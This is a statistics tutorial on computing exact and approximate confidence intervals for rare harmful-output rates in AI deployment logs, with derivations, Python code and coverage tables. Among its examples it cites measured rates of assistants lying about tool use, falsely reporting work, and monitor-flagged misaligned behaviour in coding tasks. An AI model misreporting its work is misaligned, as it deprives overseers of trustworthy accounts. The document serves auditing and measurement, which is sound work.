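# Exact and approximate confidence intervals for the rate of rare harmful outputs in AI deployment logs

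## What a rate from deployment logs measures and what an interval promises

Companies that run AI assistants log the assistants' outputs, and staff or outside auditors read samples of those logs to estimate how often the outputs are harmful. Harmful outputs can include instructions for self-harm, sexual content that the company's rules forbid, or false reports of work the assistant never did. The rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number examined. Because harmful outputs are rare, a sample of several hundred thousand may contain only a handful, and a second sample of the same size from the same log would probably contain a different number. A confidence interval is a range of rates, computed from the sample, that expresses this uncertainty. Exact intervals are calculated from the probability distribution of the count itself. If the assumptions behind that distribution hold,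 they contain the true rate at least as often as stated across repeated samples. Approximate intervals lack that guarantee but usually have a simpler formula or a narrower range.

Suppose an auditor draws 200,000 assistant turns at random from the log of a chat product, where a turn is one reply by the assistant. A grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels every turn and marks 3 as harmful. The sample size N is 200,000, the number of turns labelled harmful k is 3, and the estimated rate k/N is 0.0015%, or 1.5 per 100,000. One more harmful turn would have raised the estimate to 2.0 per 100,000, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.0.

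### The choices behind a rate

The number 1.5 per 100,000 has no meaning until the auditor says what the 100,000 are. The item, the thing that the auditor counts and labels, could be a turn, a whole conversation or a user, and the same log gives a different rate for each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. (These labels describe what users may be going through, not harmful replies, but the arithmetic is the same.)

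Converting a user rate into a message rate requires further data. If both cover the same week, the user rate divided by the message rate equals the average number of messages per active user divided by the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. For psychosis or mania this ratio is 7, which many combinations of those two averages could produce. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a user rate of 0.15% to estimate a monthly number of conversations, and warns that one user may have several such conversations and that a conversation running past a week may count more than once.

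The time window matters most when the item is a user. A longer window gives each user more chances to send or receive something that gets flagged, so the user rate rises even if the product doesn't change. A turn rate doesn't automatically rise with the length of the window, though it averages over any updates and shifts in traffic during that time.

A rate describes only the traffic left after exclusions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A screening model first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Their rates therefore do not cover anything Claude did to help malicious users.

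The measured rate can also depend heavily on which outputs are labelled harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model completed the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, and an automated monitor graded any misaligned behaviour for severity. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2, and 0.063% at severity 3 or higher, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Counting all flags instead of only those at severity 3 or higher raises the rate by a factor of about 200, a far larger change than any choice of interval formula could make.

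### From random draws to a count

Let p be the true rate, and suppose the auditor draws each item independently, with the same chance for every item in the log. Each draw then yields a harmful item with probability p. Any particular sequence with k harmful items and N − k harmless ones has probability p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), and there are C(N, k) such sequences, the number of ways to choose k positions out of N. The count K therefore follows the binomial distribution:

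P(K = k) = C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k)

Its mean is Np, the expected count, and its variance is Np(1 − p).

When N is large and p small, a simpler distribution does the same work. Write λ for the expected count Np, replace p by λ/N, and the binomial probability splits into four factors:

[N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1) / N^k] · [λ^k / k!] · (1 − λ/N)^N · (1 − λ/N)^(−k)

As N grows with λ fixed, the bracket at the front tends to 1, because it is a product of k fractions that each approach 1. The factor (1 − λ/N)^N tends to e^(−λ), and (1 − λ/N)^(−k) tends to 1. The limit is therefore the Poisson distribution, P(K = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. This approximation is nearly exact in the running example, where the expected count is 3 in 200,000 items. The probability of finding no harmful items is 0.049786 under the binomial and 0.049787 under the Poisson.

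The Poisson formula depends on the expected count λ but not on the sample size N. Three events in 200,000 items and three events in 20 million leave an auditor equally unsure about the expected count, and N enters only when the auditor divides by it to get a rate. So even a huge sample can behave like a small one when harmful items are rare. With an expected count of 3, about 5% of samples contain no harmful item, 20% contain at most one, and 8% contain six or more. If the samples had 200,000 items each, auditors of the same product would publish rates ranging from zero to 3 per 100,000 or higher.

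This derivation depends on the turns being sampled independently. An auditor who draws 20,000 conversations and reads ten turns in each also ends up with 200,000 turns, but harmful turns tend to cluster within conversations, so their count varies more than the binomial formula predicts.

### Past traffic and the system that produced it

The phrase "true rate" can refer to either of two quantities. Suppose the log for March holds M turns, of which D are harmful. The first quantity is D/M, the share of March's turns that were harmful. An auditor who labels all M turns correctly knows this share with no sampling error. The second is the system's underlying rate, the probability that the model, with its settings and filters and facing this kind of traffic, gives a harmful reply. March's log is one outcome of a random process, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and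 chance also affects which users send which requests. A rerun of the month could therefore have given a different D.

Suppose the auditor reads all 400,000 turns in the March log and classifies them correctly, finding 6 harmful. The harmful share of that past traffic is exactly 1.5 per 100,000, but the estimate of the underlying rate still has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of √6/400,000, or about 0.6 per 100,000. Similarly, if the auditor reads all 5,000 conversations in a small pilot and correctly finds none harmful, the system's underlying rate could still be above zero even though the pilot contained no harmful output.

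If the auditor reads only part of a finite log and never draws the same item twice, the count follows the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial:

P(K = k) = C(D, k) · C(M − D, N − k) / C(M, N)

Its variance is the binomial variance multiplied by the finite-population correction, (M − N)/(M − 1). This factor is very nearly 1 − f, where f = N/M is the fraction of the log in the sample. For a sample of 200,000 turns out of 100 million, the correction reduces the standard error by a negligible 0.1%. The reduction is 5% when the sample is a tenth of the log and 29% when it is half. It is reasonable to leave the correction out when the sample is less than about a tenth of the log.

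The correction is right only for the share of past traffic. Under the binomial model, the variance of k/N as an estimate of the underlying rate is p(1 − p)/N, and it splits into two parts:

p(1 − p)/N = (1 − f) · p(1 − p)/N + p(1 − p)/M

The term with 1 − f comes from reading only a sample of the log. The term with M comes from the chance events that filled the log, and the correction deletes it. Deleting it is safe for estimating how many harmful replies went out in March, but makes the interval too narrow for judging whether the system meets a limit of 1 per 100,000 or whether a new filter works. For a consumer product with hundreds of millions of turns a month, the intervals with and without the correction coincide. The difference matters for pilots, internal tools and small languages, where reading most of the log is feasible.

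### Coverage and width

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* repeats the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition. A 95% confidence interval is one generated by a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The 95% is therefore a property of the procedure. If a thousand auditors each drew 200,000 turns from the same log and applied the same formula to their own counts, coverage would be the share of their intervals that contained the true rate. The nominal level is the coverage that the formula's users claim, here 95%.

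For 3 events in 200,000, one standard exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. An auditor cannot conclude from this that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists that conclusion among the common fallacies, because once the interval has been computed, it either contains the true value or does not. Softer wording has the same problem. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, objects to a 1999 description of the interval as the range where the true mean "is likely to reside", because that also assigns a likelihood to a fixed quantity.

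This distinction matters when, for example, an auditor's last ten monthly samples all pointed to about 0.3 per 100,000. Three events this month are then more likely an unlucky draw than a sign of a rate near 4 per 100,000, but the interval uses only this month's count. A probability statement about the rate itself needs a prior distribution, a formal description of what the auditor believed beforehand, and Bayesian intervals start from one.

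A 95% interval also does not contain 95% of the estimates that later samples would give. *On variation and uncertainty* cites a demonstration by Cumming and colleagues that the mean of a repeat sample falls inside the original 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the repeat sample has its own chance error. The figure is similar for rare counts, at about 84% with an expected count of 3 and exact intervals.

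Coverage also depends on every assumption behind the formula. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 100,000. A sample of 200,000 turns then contains two false flags on average, which would be most of the 3 flags the auditor found. No interval formula that assumes the labels are correct will account for this error.

The width of an interval, the distance from its lower end to its upper end, also matters. An interval from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000 has perfect coverage but is useless. To compare widths across different rates, it helps to divide half the width by the estimated rate, which gives the relative margin. For the 3 events it is about 136%. Sharma and colleagues report one of their rarer outcomes, signs that a user had in fact acted against their own values, in 0.018% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.021% and a relative margin of about 14%. This margin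 is much smaller because the rate is based on more events, roughly 270 conversations out of 1.5 million.

### How OpenAI measured rates in ChatGPT traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once released. They took conversations that users had held with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and later compared the rates of misbehavior in those replies with the rates in real traffic. According to OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026.

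The item was an assistant turn. The team sampled user turns uniformly, cut each conversation off after the sampled turn, and graded only the reply that followed. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, with a separate prompt for each of twenty categories. Eleven categories covered content such as harassment or extremism, and nine mostly covered misaligned conduct, such as lying about using tools. The sample excluded users who had not allowed their data to be used for model improvement, temporary chats, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from the API and the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues note that their rates best represent this filtered traffic and measure what their fixed graders flag.

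They used the binomial model, treating each sampled turn as one trial with a fixed chance of being flagged. The error bars on their main charts of category rates show one Bernoulli standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the estimated rate. In the running example the standard error is 0.87 per 100,000, so the bar would run from 0.63 to 2.37. The charts' captions state this convention, but a reader used to 95% intervals can easily miss it. As *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* explains, an estimate plus or minus one standard error is, in a large sample, only a 68% interval; a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way.

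For rare events, even the 68% coverage of the one-standard-error bar is unreliable, however large N is. The bar contains the true rate in 72% of samples when the expected count is 3, in 55% when it is 1, and in only 30% when it is one half. If the sample contains no events, the bar has zero length. Doubling the bar does not fix the problem. For 3 events, its lower end falls below zero, which is impossible for a rate, and its upper end is about 3.2 per 100,000, well below the exact interval's 4.4.

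Calculating a proper 95% interval requires k and N, which readers cannot always recover from published rates. The table lists the sample sizes that Williams and colleagues report, their production rates for extremism (one of the rarest categories), and the product of the two.

| Model | Sampling window | Conversations | Extremism per 100,000 turns | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug – 11 Nov 2025 | ≈ 200,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
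| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov – 9 Dec 2025 | ≈ 200,000 | 2.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 – 31 Jan 2026 | ≈ 200,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 – 26 Mar 2026 | ≈ 700,000 | 4.6 | 32 |

With 200,000 items, the smallest rate above zero is 0.5 per 100,000, so the 0.1 for GPT-5, which would imply 0.2 of an event, must rest on a different denominator or a further calculation. The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the production samples as "at least on the order of 200,000 conversations per model", so some may be larger. The figure of 32 for GPT-5.4 is also uncertain, because the paper's detailed tables take their rates from a validation split of unstated size. For the simulated rates, the team added half an event to each count before dividing, so zero events in 200,000 would appear as 0.25 per 100,000.

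Small errors in guessing the event count matter little for common categories. A rate of 70.4 per 100,000 for harassment by GPT-5.1 implies about 141 events in 200,000, and an error of a few events would barely change the interval. For extremism, a reader who guesses 4 when the count was 6 gets a materially different interval, and the rarest categories are often the ones a safety auditor cares about most.

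Publishing both the count and the total avoids the problem. In the GPT-6 Astra test, OpenAI reports 34 flags at severity 3 or higher among 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. Readers can calculate from these numbers that Astra's rate was about 63 flags per 100,000 tasks, with an exact 95% interval from roughly 43 to 88.

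## Computing the exact and approximate intervals from a small count

For 3 harmful turns in 200,000, the exact interval is about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. It contains all the rates under which a count of 3 would not be very surprising. To find it, we test candidate rates one at a time and keep those that pass. We can construct the Wald and Wilson intervals the same way with a cruder test, while the Jeffreys interval starts from a Bayesian prior.

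### The Clopper-Pearson interval

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gave charts for finding the limits for a proportion. Software now computes these limits using the same construction.

If the true rate were 0.2 per 100,000, samples of 200,000 turns would contain 0.4 harmful turns on average, and only 0.8% of samples would contain 3 or more. The auditor therefore rejects 0.2 as too low. If the true rate were 0.5 per 100,000, 8% of samples would contain 3 or more, so the auditor keeps 0.5 as a candidate. The lower limit lies between these two rates, where the chance of 3 or more harmful turns is exactly 2.5%.

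The upper limit comes from the opposite test, which rejects a rate as too high if fewer than 2.5% of samples would contain 3 or fewer harmful turns. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, only 1.0% of samples would, so the auditor rejects that rate. At 4 per 100,000, 4.2% would, so that rate stays in the interval. The threshold is 2.5% because the 5% error allowed by a 95% interval is split equally between the two tests.

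In general, for a count k between 1 and N − 1, the limits p_L and p_U solve two equations:

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(N, j) · p_L^j · (1 − p_L)^(N − j) = 0.025, summing over j from k to N

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(N, j) · p_U^j · (1 − p_U)^(N − j) = 0.025, summing over j from 0 to k

If k is 0, no candidate rate can be too low, so the lower limit is 0. If k equals N, the upper limit is 1.

The interval is called "exact" because this construction guarantees at least a 95% probability that it contains the true rate. The interval misses the true rate only when the count falls in one of the two rejected tails, and each tail has a probability of at most 2.5% under the true rate. That probability is usually smaller because counts are whole numbers, so a tail rarely has a probability of exactly 2.5%.

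The equations have no simple algebraic solution, but Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, shows how a standard identity reduces each to a quantile of a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The reason for the identity is easy to see. Give each of the N items a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and call the item harmful if its number is below p. At least k items are then harmful exactly when the k-th smallest number is below p. The k-th smallest of N uniform numbers follows the Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution, so P(K ≥ k) is the probability that this Beta variable falls below p. Setting that probability to 0.025 gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, P(K ≤ k) = 0.025 means P(K ≥ k + 1) = 0.975, and the same argument applies with k + 1 in place of k:

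p_L = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1)

p_U = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k)

For the running example, these are quantiles of Beta(3, 199,998) and Beta(4, 199,997), equal to 0.31 and 4.38 per 100,000. Multiplying by N gives limits for the expected count of 0.62 and 8.77 events. Limits in events are easier to compare across methods, and dividing by N recovers the rate.

Thulin describes several exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper-Pearson because they don't limit the error in each tail to 2.5%. However, the 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval can extend outside the 95% one, and Sterne's method sometimes produces two separate ranges. The Clopper-Pearson interval has neither problem, and most statistical packages include it.

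### The exact Poisson interval

The Poisson version replaces the binomial tail probabilities with Poisson ones. Its limits λ_L and λ_U for the expected count solve

Σ e^(−λ_L) · λ_L^j / j! = 0.025, summing over j from k upwards

Σ e^(−λ_U) · λ_U^j / j! = 0.025, summing over j from 0 to k

A quantile again replaces trial and error. Imagine events that arrive at random, one per hour on average. At least k of them arrive within λ hours exactly when the waiting time for the k-th event is λ or less. Twice that waiting time follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, so

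λ_L = ½ × the 2.5% quantile of chi-square with 2k degrees of freedom

λ_U = ½ × the 97.5% quantile of chi-square with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom

For 3 events, the degrees of freedom are 6 and 8, and the quantiles are 1.237 and 17.535. Halving the quantiles gives limits of 0.62 and 8.77. The teaching table *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists these limits for every count from 0 to 30, so an auditor can look them up without software.

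In *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* (1936), Garwood obtained the limits this way, taking many of them from an existing chi-square table. Garwood's own table gives one-sided limits at 5% and 1%, so it does not include the usual two-sided 95% limits. For 3 events, the 5% limits are 0.82 and 7.75, which together form a 90% interval.

The following Python function computes both exact intervals as rates:

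```python
from scipy.stats import beta, chi2

def exact_limits(k, N, level=0.95):
    a = (1 - level) / 2
    cp_low  = beta.ppf(a, k, N - k + 1) if k > 0 else 0.0
    cp_high = beta.ppf(1 - a, k + 1, N - k) if k < N else 1.0
    po_low  = chi2.ppf(a, 2 * k) / (2 * N) if k > 0 else 0.0
    po_high = chi2.ppf(1 - a, 2 * k + 2) / (2 * N)
    return (cp_low, cp_high), (po_low, po_high)

for low, high in exact_limits(3, 200_000):
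    print(f"{1e5 * low:.4f} to {1e5 * high:.4f} per 100,000")
```

The code prints "0.3093 to 4.3836 per 100,000" twice, first for the Clopper-Pearson interval and then for the Poisson interval. In R, `binom.test(3, 200000)` and `poisson.test(3, 200000)` report the same intervals as proportions.

### Why the two exact intervals agree

A theorem limits how much the binomial and Poisson distributions can differ. This difference is usually measured by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of counts. If the distance is 0.001, their tail probabilities differ by at most 0.001.

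In *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution*, Le Cam (1960) studied the number of successes in independent trials whose success probabilities p_1, p_2, … may differ. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the resulting upper bound, Σ p_i², on the distance between this count and a Poisson variable with the same mean. If all N trials have the same probability p, the bound is Np².

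The proof pairs each trial with a Poisson variable of mean p_i and makes the two agree as often as possible. The trial equals 0 with probability 1 − p_i, and the Poisson variable equals 0 slightly more often, so both can be 0 with probability 1 − p_i. Both can be 1 with probability p_i · e^(−p_i), which is the probability that the Poisson variable equals 1. They therefore disagree with probability p_i(1 − e^(−p_i)), which is at most p_i². The two totals can differ only if some pair disagrees, and the probability of that is at most the sum of p_i² over all pairs.

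At a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 and N = 200,000, the bound Np² is 0.000045. At the upper limit of 4.38 per 100,000, it is 0.00038, so a Poisson tail of 0.025 corresponds to a binomial tail between 0.0246 and 0.0254. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) quotes a sharper bound by Barbour and Hall, (1 − e^(−Np)) · p, which is never more than p. With that bound, the range is 0.02496 to 0.02504. The upper limits from the two exact methods differ by about 0.0001 of an event, so the choice between them does not matter here.

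The theorem also covers items with unequal risks, which matters when an auditor reads a whole log to estimate the system's underlying rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 turns concern a dangerous subject and each has a 0.2% chance of a harmful reply, while the other 199,000 together contribute one expected harmful reply. The expected count is 3 as before, and Σ p_i² is about 0.004, so the Poisson remains a good approximation. The theorem still requires independence, however small the individual probabilities are.

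The Clopper-Pearson and Poisson limits agree closely only when the rate is low. Park and Leemis computed the Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 successes in 10 trials as 6.67% to 65.2%, or 0.67 to 6.52 events. The upper limit is well below the Poisson limit of 8.77 because a rate of 30% is not rare. For 3 events in 100 the limits are 0.62 and 8.52, and for 3 in 1,000 they are 0.62 and 8.74. For larger N the limits in events barely change, and dividing them by N gives the interval for the rate. For 3 events in 20 million turns, that interval is 0.003 to 0.044 per 100,000 turns.

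### Events per hour or per token

Some logs have no natural number of trials. An AI agent may work for hours on a single task, and one session can contain several harmful actions or none. Under the binomial model, each session is either harmful or harmless, so a session with four harmful actions counts the same as a session with one. Under the Poisson model, the rate is the total number of harmful actions divided by the exposure, such as hours of operation or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

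Suppose agents run for 12,000 hours and take 3 unauthorised actions. The limits for the expected count are again 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing the count and its limits by 12 gives an estimate of 0.25 actions per 1,000 hours, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.73. Medical researchers use the same calculation for diseases that flare up repeatedly, since a patient, like an agent, can have more than one event. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* divides the Poisson limits for the number of relapses by the person-years of follow-up.

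Garwood described the Poisson as the distribution for "random and independent events in time or space". The rate can vary over time, for example because the agents do riskier work on weekdays, and the total is still Poisson as long as one event doesn't make the next more or less likely. That condition is doubtful for an agent that repeats a failed action until somebody stops it, so an auditor could count each run of repeated actions as one event.

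### Five approximate intervals

The formulas for approximate intervals usually appear in binomial form. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2023) lists the Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull formulas beside Clopper-Pearson and studies rates from one in ten to one in a million. At the low end of that range, the formulas become simpler because 1 − p is practically 1 and adding a few items to N barely changes it. Below, p̂ is k/N and z is 1.96, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 2.5%, so z² is 3.84.

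The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), or in events, k ± z√k

The Wald interval treats the estimate as normally distributed and takes the standard error from the sample. For 3 events the standard error is √3 = 1.73 events, and the interval runs from −0.39 to 6.39. The lower limit is negative, but a more serious problem is that a sample with too few events also produces too small a standard error. If the expected count is 8, the standard deviation is √8 = 2.83, so a count of 3 is 1.8 standard deviations low, which is not rare enough to reject 8. The Wald calculation divides the same gap of 5 events by 1.73, gets 2.9, and rejects 8.

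The Wilson interval corrects this by using the standard error that each candidate rate implies. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace it to a paper by Edwin B. Wilson from 1927 and give the Poisson version as well. An expected count λ stays in the interval if k is within z√λ of it. Squaring (k − λ)² ≤ z²λ and collecting terms gives a quadratic condition:

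λ² − (2k + z²)λ + k² ≤ 0

Its two roots are the limits:

k + z²/2 ± z · √(k + z²/4)

For 3 events this is 4.92 ± 3.90, or 1.02 to 8.82. The full binomial formula is

(k + z²/2)/(N + z²) ± z/(N + z²) · √(N · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

The product of the two roots is k², so the observed count is the geometric mean of the limits. Here the limits are 3 divided by 2.94 and 3 multiplied by 2.94. The interval is therefore symmetric around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that vary by factors of ten.

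Agresti and Coull wanted something that students could remember. They noticed that the centre of the Wilson interval is the rate one would get after adding z²/2, or about 2, successes and as many failures to the data. Their interval applies the Wald formula to the enlarged sample. With p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(N + z²), it is

p̃ ± z · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(N + z²)), or in events, k + z²/2 ± z · √(k + z²/2)

The Agresti-Coull interval adds about two successes and two failures to the sample. In a sample of 20, this pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. In a sample of 200,000, the extra failures make almost no difference, but the extra successes raise the count from 3 to about 5. The limits for 3 events are 0.57 and 9.27, or 0.62 and 9.38 if exactly 2 are added. The Agresti-Coull interval is always at least as wide as the Wilson interval, because it has z²/2 under the square root where the Wilson formula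 has z²/4. In this example it is also wider than the exact interval, although auditors usually choose an approximate method to get a narrower one.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval that starts with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) and so puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Multiplying this density by the binomial probability of the data, p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), gives a Beta(k + 1/2, N − k + 1/2) posterior. The limits are the posterior's 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. For rare events, the limits multiplied by N are approximately half the corresponding chi-square quantiles with 2k + 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.84 and 8.01 for 3 events.

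Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. This is easy to see for rare events because, with a count of 3, the exact method uses 6 degrees of freedom for its lower limit and 8 for its upper limit, while Jeffreys uses 7 for both. The mean of the Jeffreys posterior is (k + 1/2)/(N + 1), almost the same as the estimate Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported for simulated ChatGPT traffic after adding half an event to each count.

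The mid-P interval modifies the exact tests directly. The Clopper-Pearson test for rates that are too low adds up the probability of the observed count and of everything above it. The mid-P test, which Agresti and Coull credit to H. O. Lancaster's work in 1961, includes only half the probability of the observed count. The limits solve

P(K > k) + ½ P(K = k) = 0.025 for the lower limit

P(K < k) + ½ P(K = k) = 0.025 for the upper limit

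Because each tail is smaller, each test rejects more candidates, and the interval narrows on both sides.

Solving the two equations numerically for 3 events gives mid-P limits of 0.76 and 8.16. Brown and colleagues also write the upper limit as the average of two Beta quantiles, which is only approximate. For 3 events the average is 8.00, closer to the Jeffreys limit than to the mid-P limit.

| Method | Limits in events | Limits per 100,000 turns |
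|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.31 to 4.38 |
| Exact Poisson | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.31 to 4.38 |
| Wald | −0.39 to 6.39 | −0.20 to 3.20 |
| Wilson | 1.02 to 8.82 | 0.51 to 4.41 |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.57 to 9.27 | 0.29 to 4.63 |
| Jeffreys | 0.84 to 8.01 | 0.42 to 4.00 |
| Mid-P | 0.76 to 8.16 | 0.38 to 4.08 |

All the methods except Wald give upper limits between 4.0 and 4.6 per 100,000, so the choice of method could still decide a close case. If a company had promised to stay below 4.2 per 100,000, the Jeffreys and mid-P intervals would lie entirely below that level, but the exact, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals would extend above it. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the count.

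### Where the methods converge

The next table gives confidence limits on the number of events for a range of observed counts. Dividing these limits by N gives limits on the rate, as long as the rate is low.

| Count k | Exact Poisson | Wald | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.84 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 1.02 to 8.82 |
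| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 0.62 to 9.38 | 2.14 to 11.71 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 3.80 to 16.20 | 5.43 to 18.41 |
| 30 | 20.24 to 42.83 | 19.26 to 40.74 | 21.02 to 42.83 |
| 100 | 81.36 to 121.63 | 80.40 to 119.60 | 82.23 to 121.61 |

The exact and Wilson upper limits differ by no more than 0.1 events at counts of 1 or more. The Wald upper limit is about two events too low at all of these counts. That shortfall is 79% of the estimate at a count of 3, 22% at 10, 7% at 30 and 2% at 100, so the Wald interval becomes acceptable at large counts only because two events are then a small fraction of the estimate.

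Thulin's large-sample formulas for the Clopper-Pearson limits explain the constant gap. For rare events, the exact lower limit is about (z² − 1)/3 = 0.95 events above the Wald lower limit, and the exact upper limit is about (z² + 2)/3 = 1.95 events above the Wald upper limit. Both Wilson limits are about z²/2 = 1.92 events above the corresponding Wald limits. At large counts, the exact and Wilson intervals therefore have nearly the same upper limit, but their lower limits remain almost one event apart.

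A similar convergence occurs in vaccine trials. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* compares five intervals, most of them converted from intervals for a binomial proportion, and finds that their widths are very similar once a trial has recorded 60 cases.

For the 34 serious flags in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra test, the choice of formula already matters little. The exact interval is 43 to 88 per 100,000 tasks, the Wilson interval is 45 to 88, and the Wald interval is 42 to 84. For the extremism rate of GPT-5.1, the exact interval is 0.5 to 5.1 per 100,000 if the unpublished count was 4, and 1.1 to 6.5 if it was 6. The Wilson upper limit for a count of 4 is also 5.1, so a two-event error in the count changes the upper limit far more than switching from the exact formula to Wilson's.

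## How often each interval contains the true rate when events are few

For 3 harmful turns in 200,000, the Wald interval ends at 3.2 per 100,000, while the other intervals end at 4.0 or higher. An auditor can't tell from one sample which formula to trust, because the true rate is unknown. But we can calculate coverage without any data. We assume a true rate, list every possible count, compute the interval for each, and add up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the assumed rate.

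Agresti and Coull write this as a sum over the possible counts:

coverage(p) = Σ I(k, p) · P(K = k), summing over k from 0 to N

Here I(k, p) is 1 if the interval for count k contains p, and 0 otherwise. When harmful items are rare, the probabilities and the interval limits, measured in events, depend only on the expected count, so one calculation holds for every large N with the same expected count.

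### A worked case with one expected event

Suppose the true rate is 0.5 per 100,000 turns, so samples of 200,000 turns contain one harmful turn on average. The table gives the probability of each count and each method's limits, in events. Intervals in bold contain the true value of 1.

| Count | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.79% | 0 to 0 | **0 to 3.84** | **0 to 3.69** |
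| 1 | 36.79% | **−0.96 to 2.96** | **0.18 to 5.66** | **0.03 to 5.57** |
| 2 | 18.39% | **−0.77 to 4.77** | **0.55 to 7.29** | **0.24 to 7.22** |
| 3 | 6.13% | **−0.39 to 6.39** | 1.02 to 8.82 | **0.62 to 8.77** |
| 4 | 1.53% | **0.08 to 7.92** | 1.56 to 10.29 | 1.09 to 10.24 |
| 5 | 0.31% | **0.62 to 9.38** | 2.14 to 11.71 | 1.62 to 11.67 |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 1.20 or higher | 2.75 or higher | 2.20 or higher |

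Adding the probabilities in bold gives a coverage of about 63% for Wald, 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson. Nearly all Wald failures come from the first row, where the interval shrinks to the single point 0. Wald coverage falls further as harmful outputs get rarer. With an expected count of 0.1, about 90% of samples contain no event, so Wald coverage is under 10%.

The same sum for larger expected counts gives the following coverage.

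| Expected count | Wald | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The mid-P interval has the same coverage as Jeffreys at all five expected counts. The Agresti-Coull interval has the same coverage as Wilson except at an expected count of 1, where its coverage is 98.1%. The exact Poisson interval has coverage similar to Clopper-Pearson at all five counts.

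### Why a large sample does not rescue the Wald interval

The coverage of the 95% Wald interval can fall sharply when N increases by one, although the usual defence of the interval is that the estimate becomes normally distributed as N grows. Brown and colleagues tested this with a true rate of 0.005. Coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at N = 591, then falls to 0.792 at N = 592. It recovers to 0.948 at N = 953 and drops to 0.852 at N = 954. It drops again at N = 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876.

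These drops occur where the expected count passes a Wald upper limit, expressed as a number of events. For a sample with one event, the upper limit is 2.96 events. The expected count is 2.955 at N = 591, just inside that limit, and 2.960 at N = 592, just outside it. From then on, the interval from any sample with exactly one event misses the true rate, and such samples have a probability of about 15%. The other drops occur where the expected count passes 4.77, 6.39, 7.92 and 9.38, the upper limits for 2, 3, 4 and 5 events.

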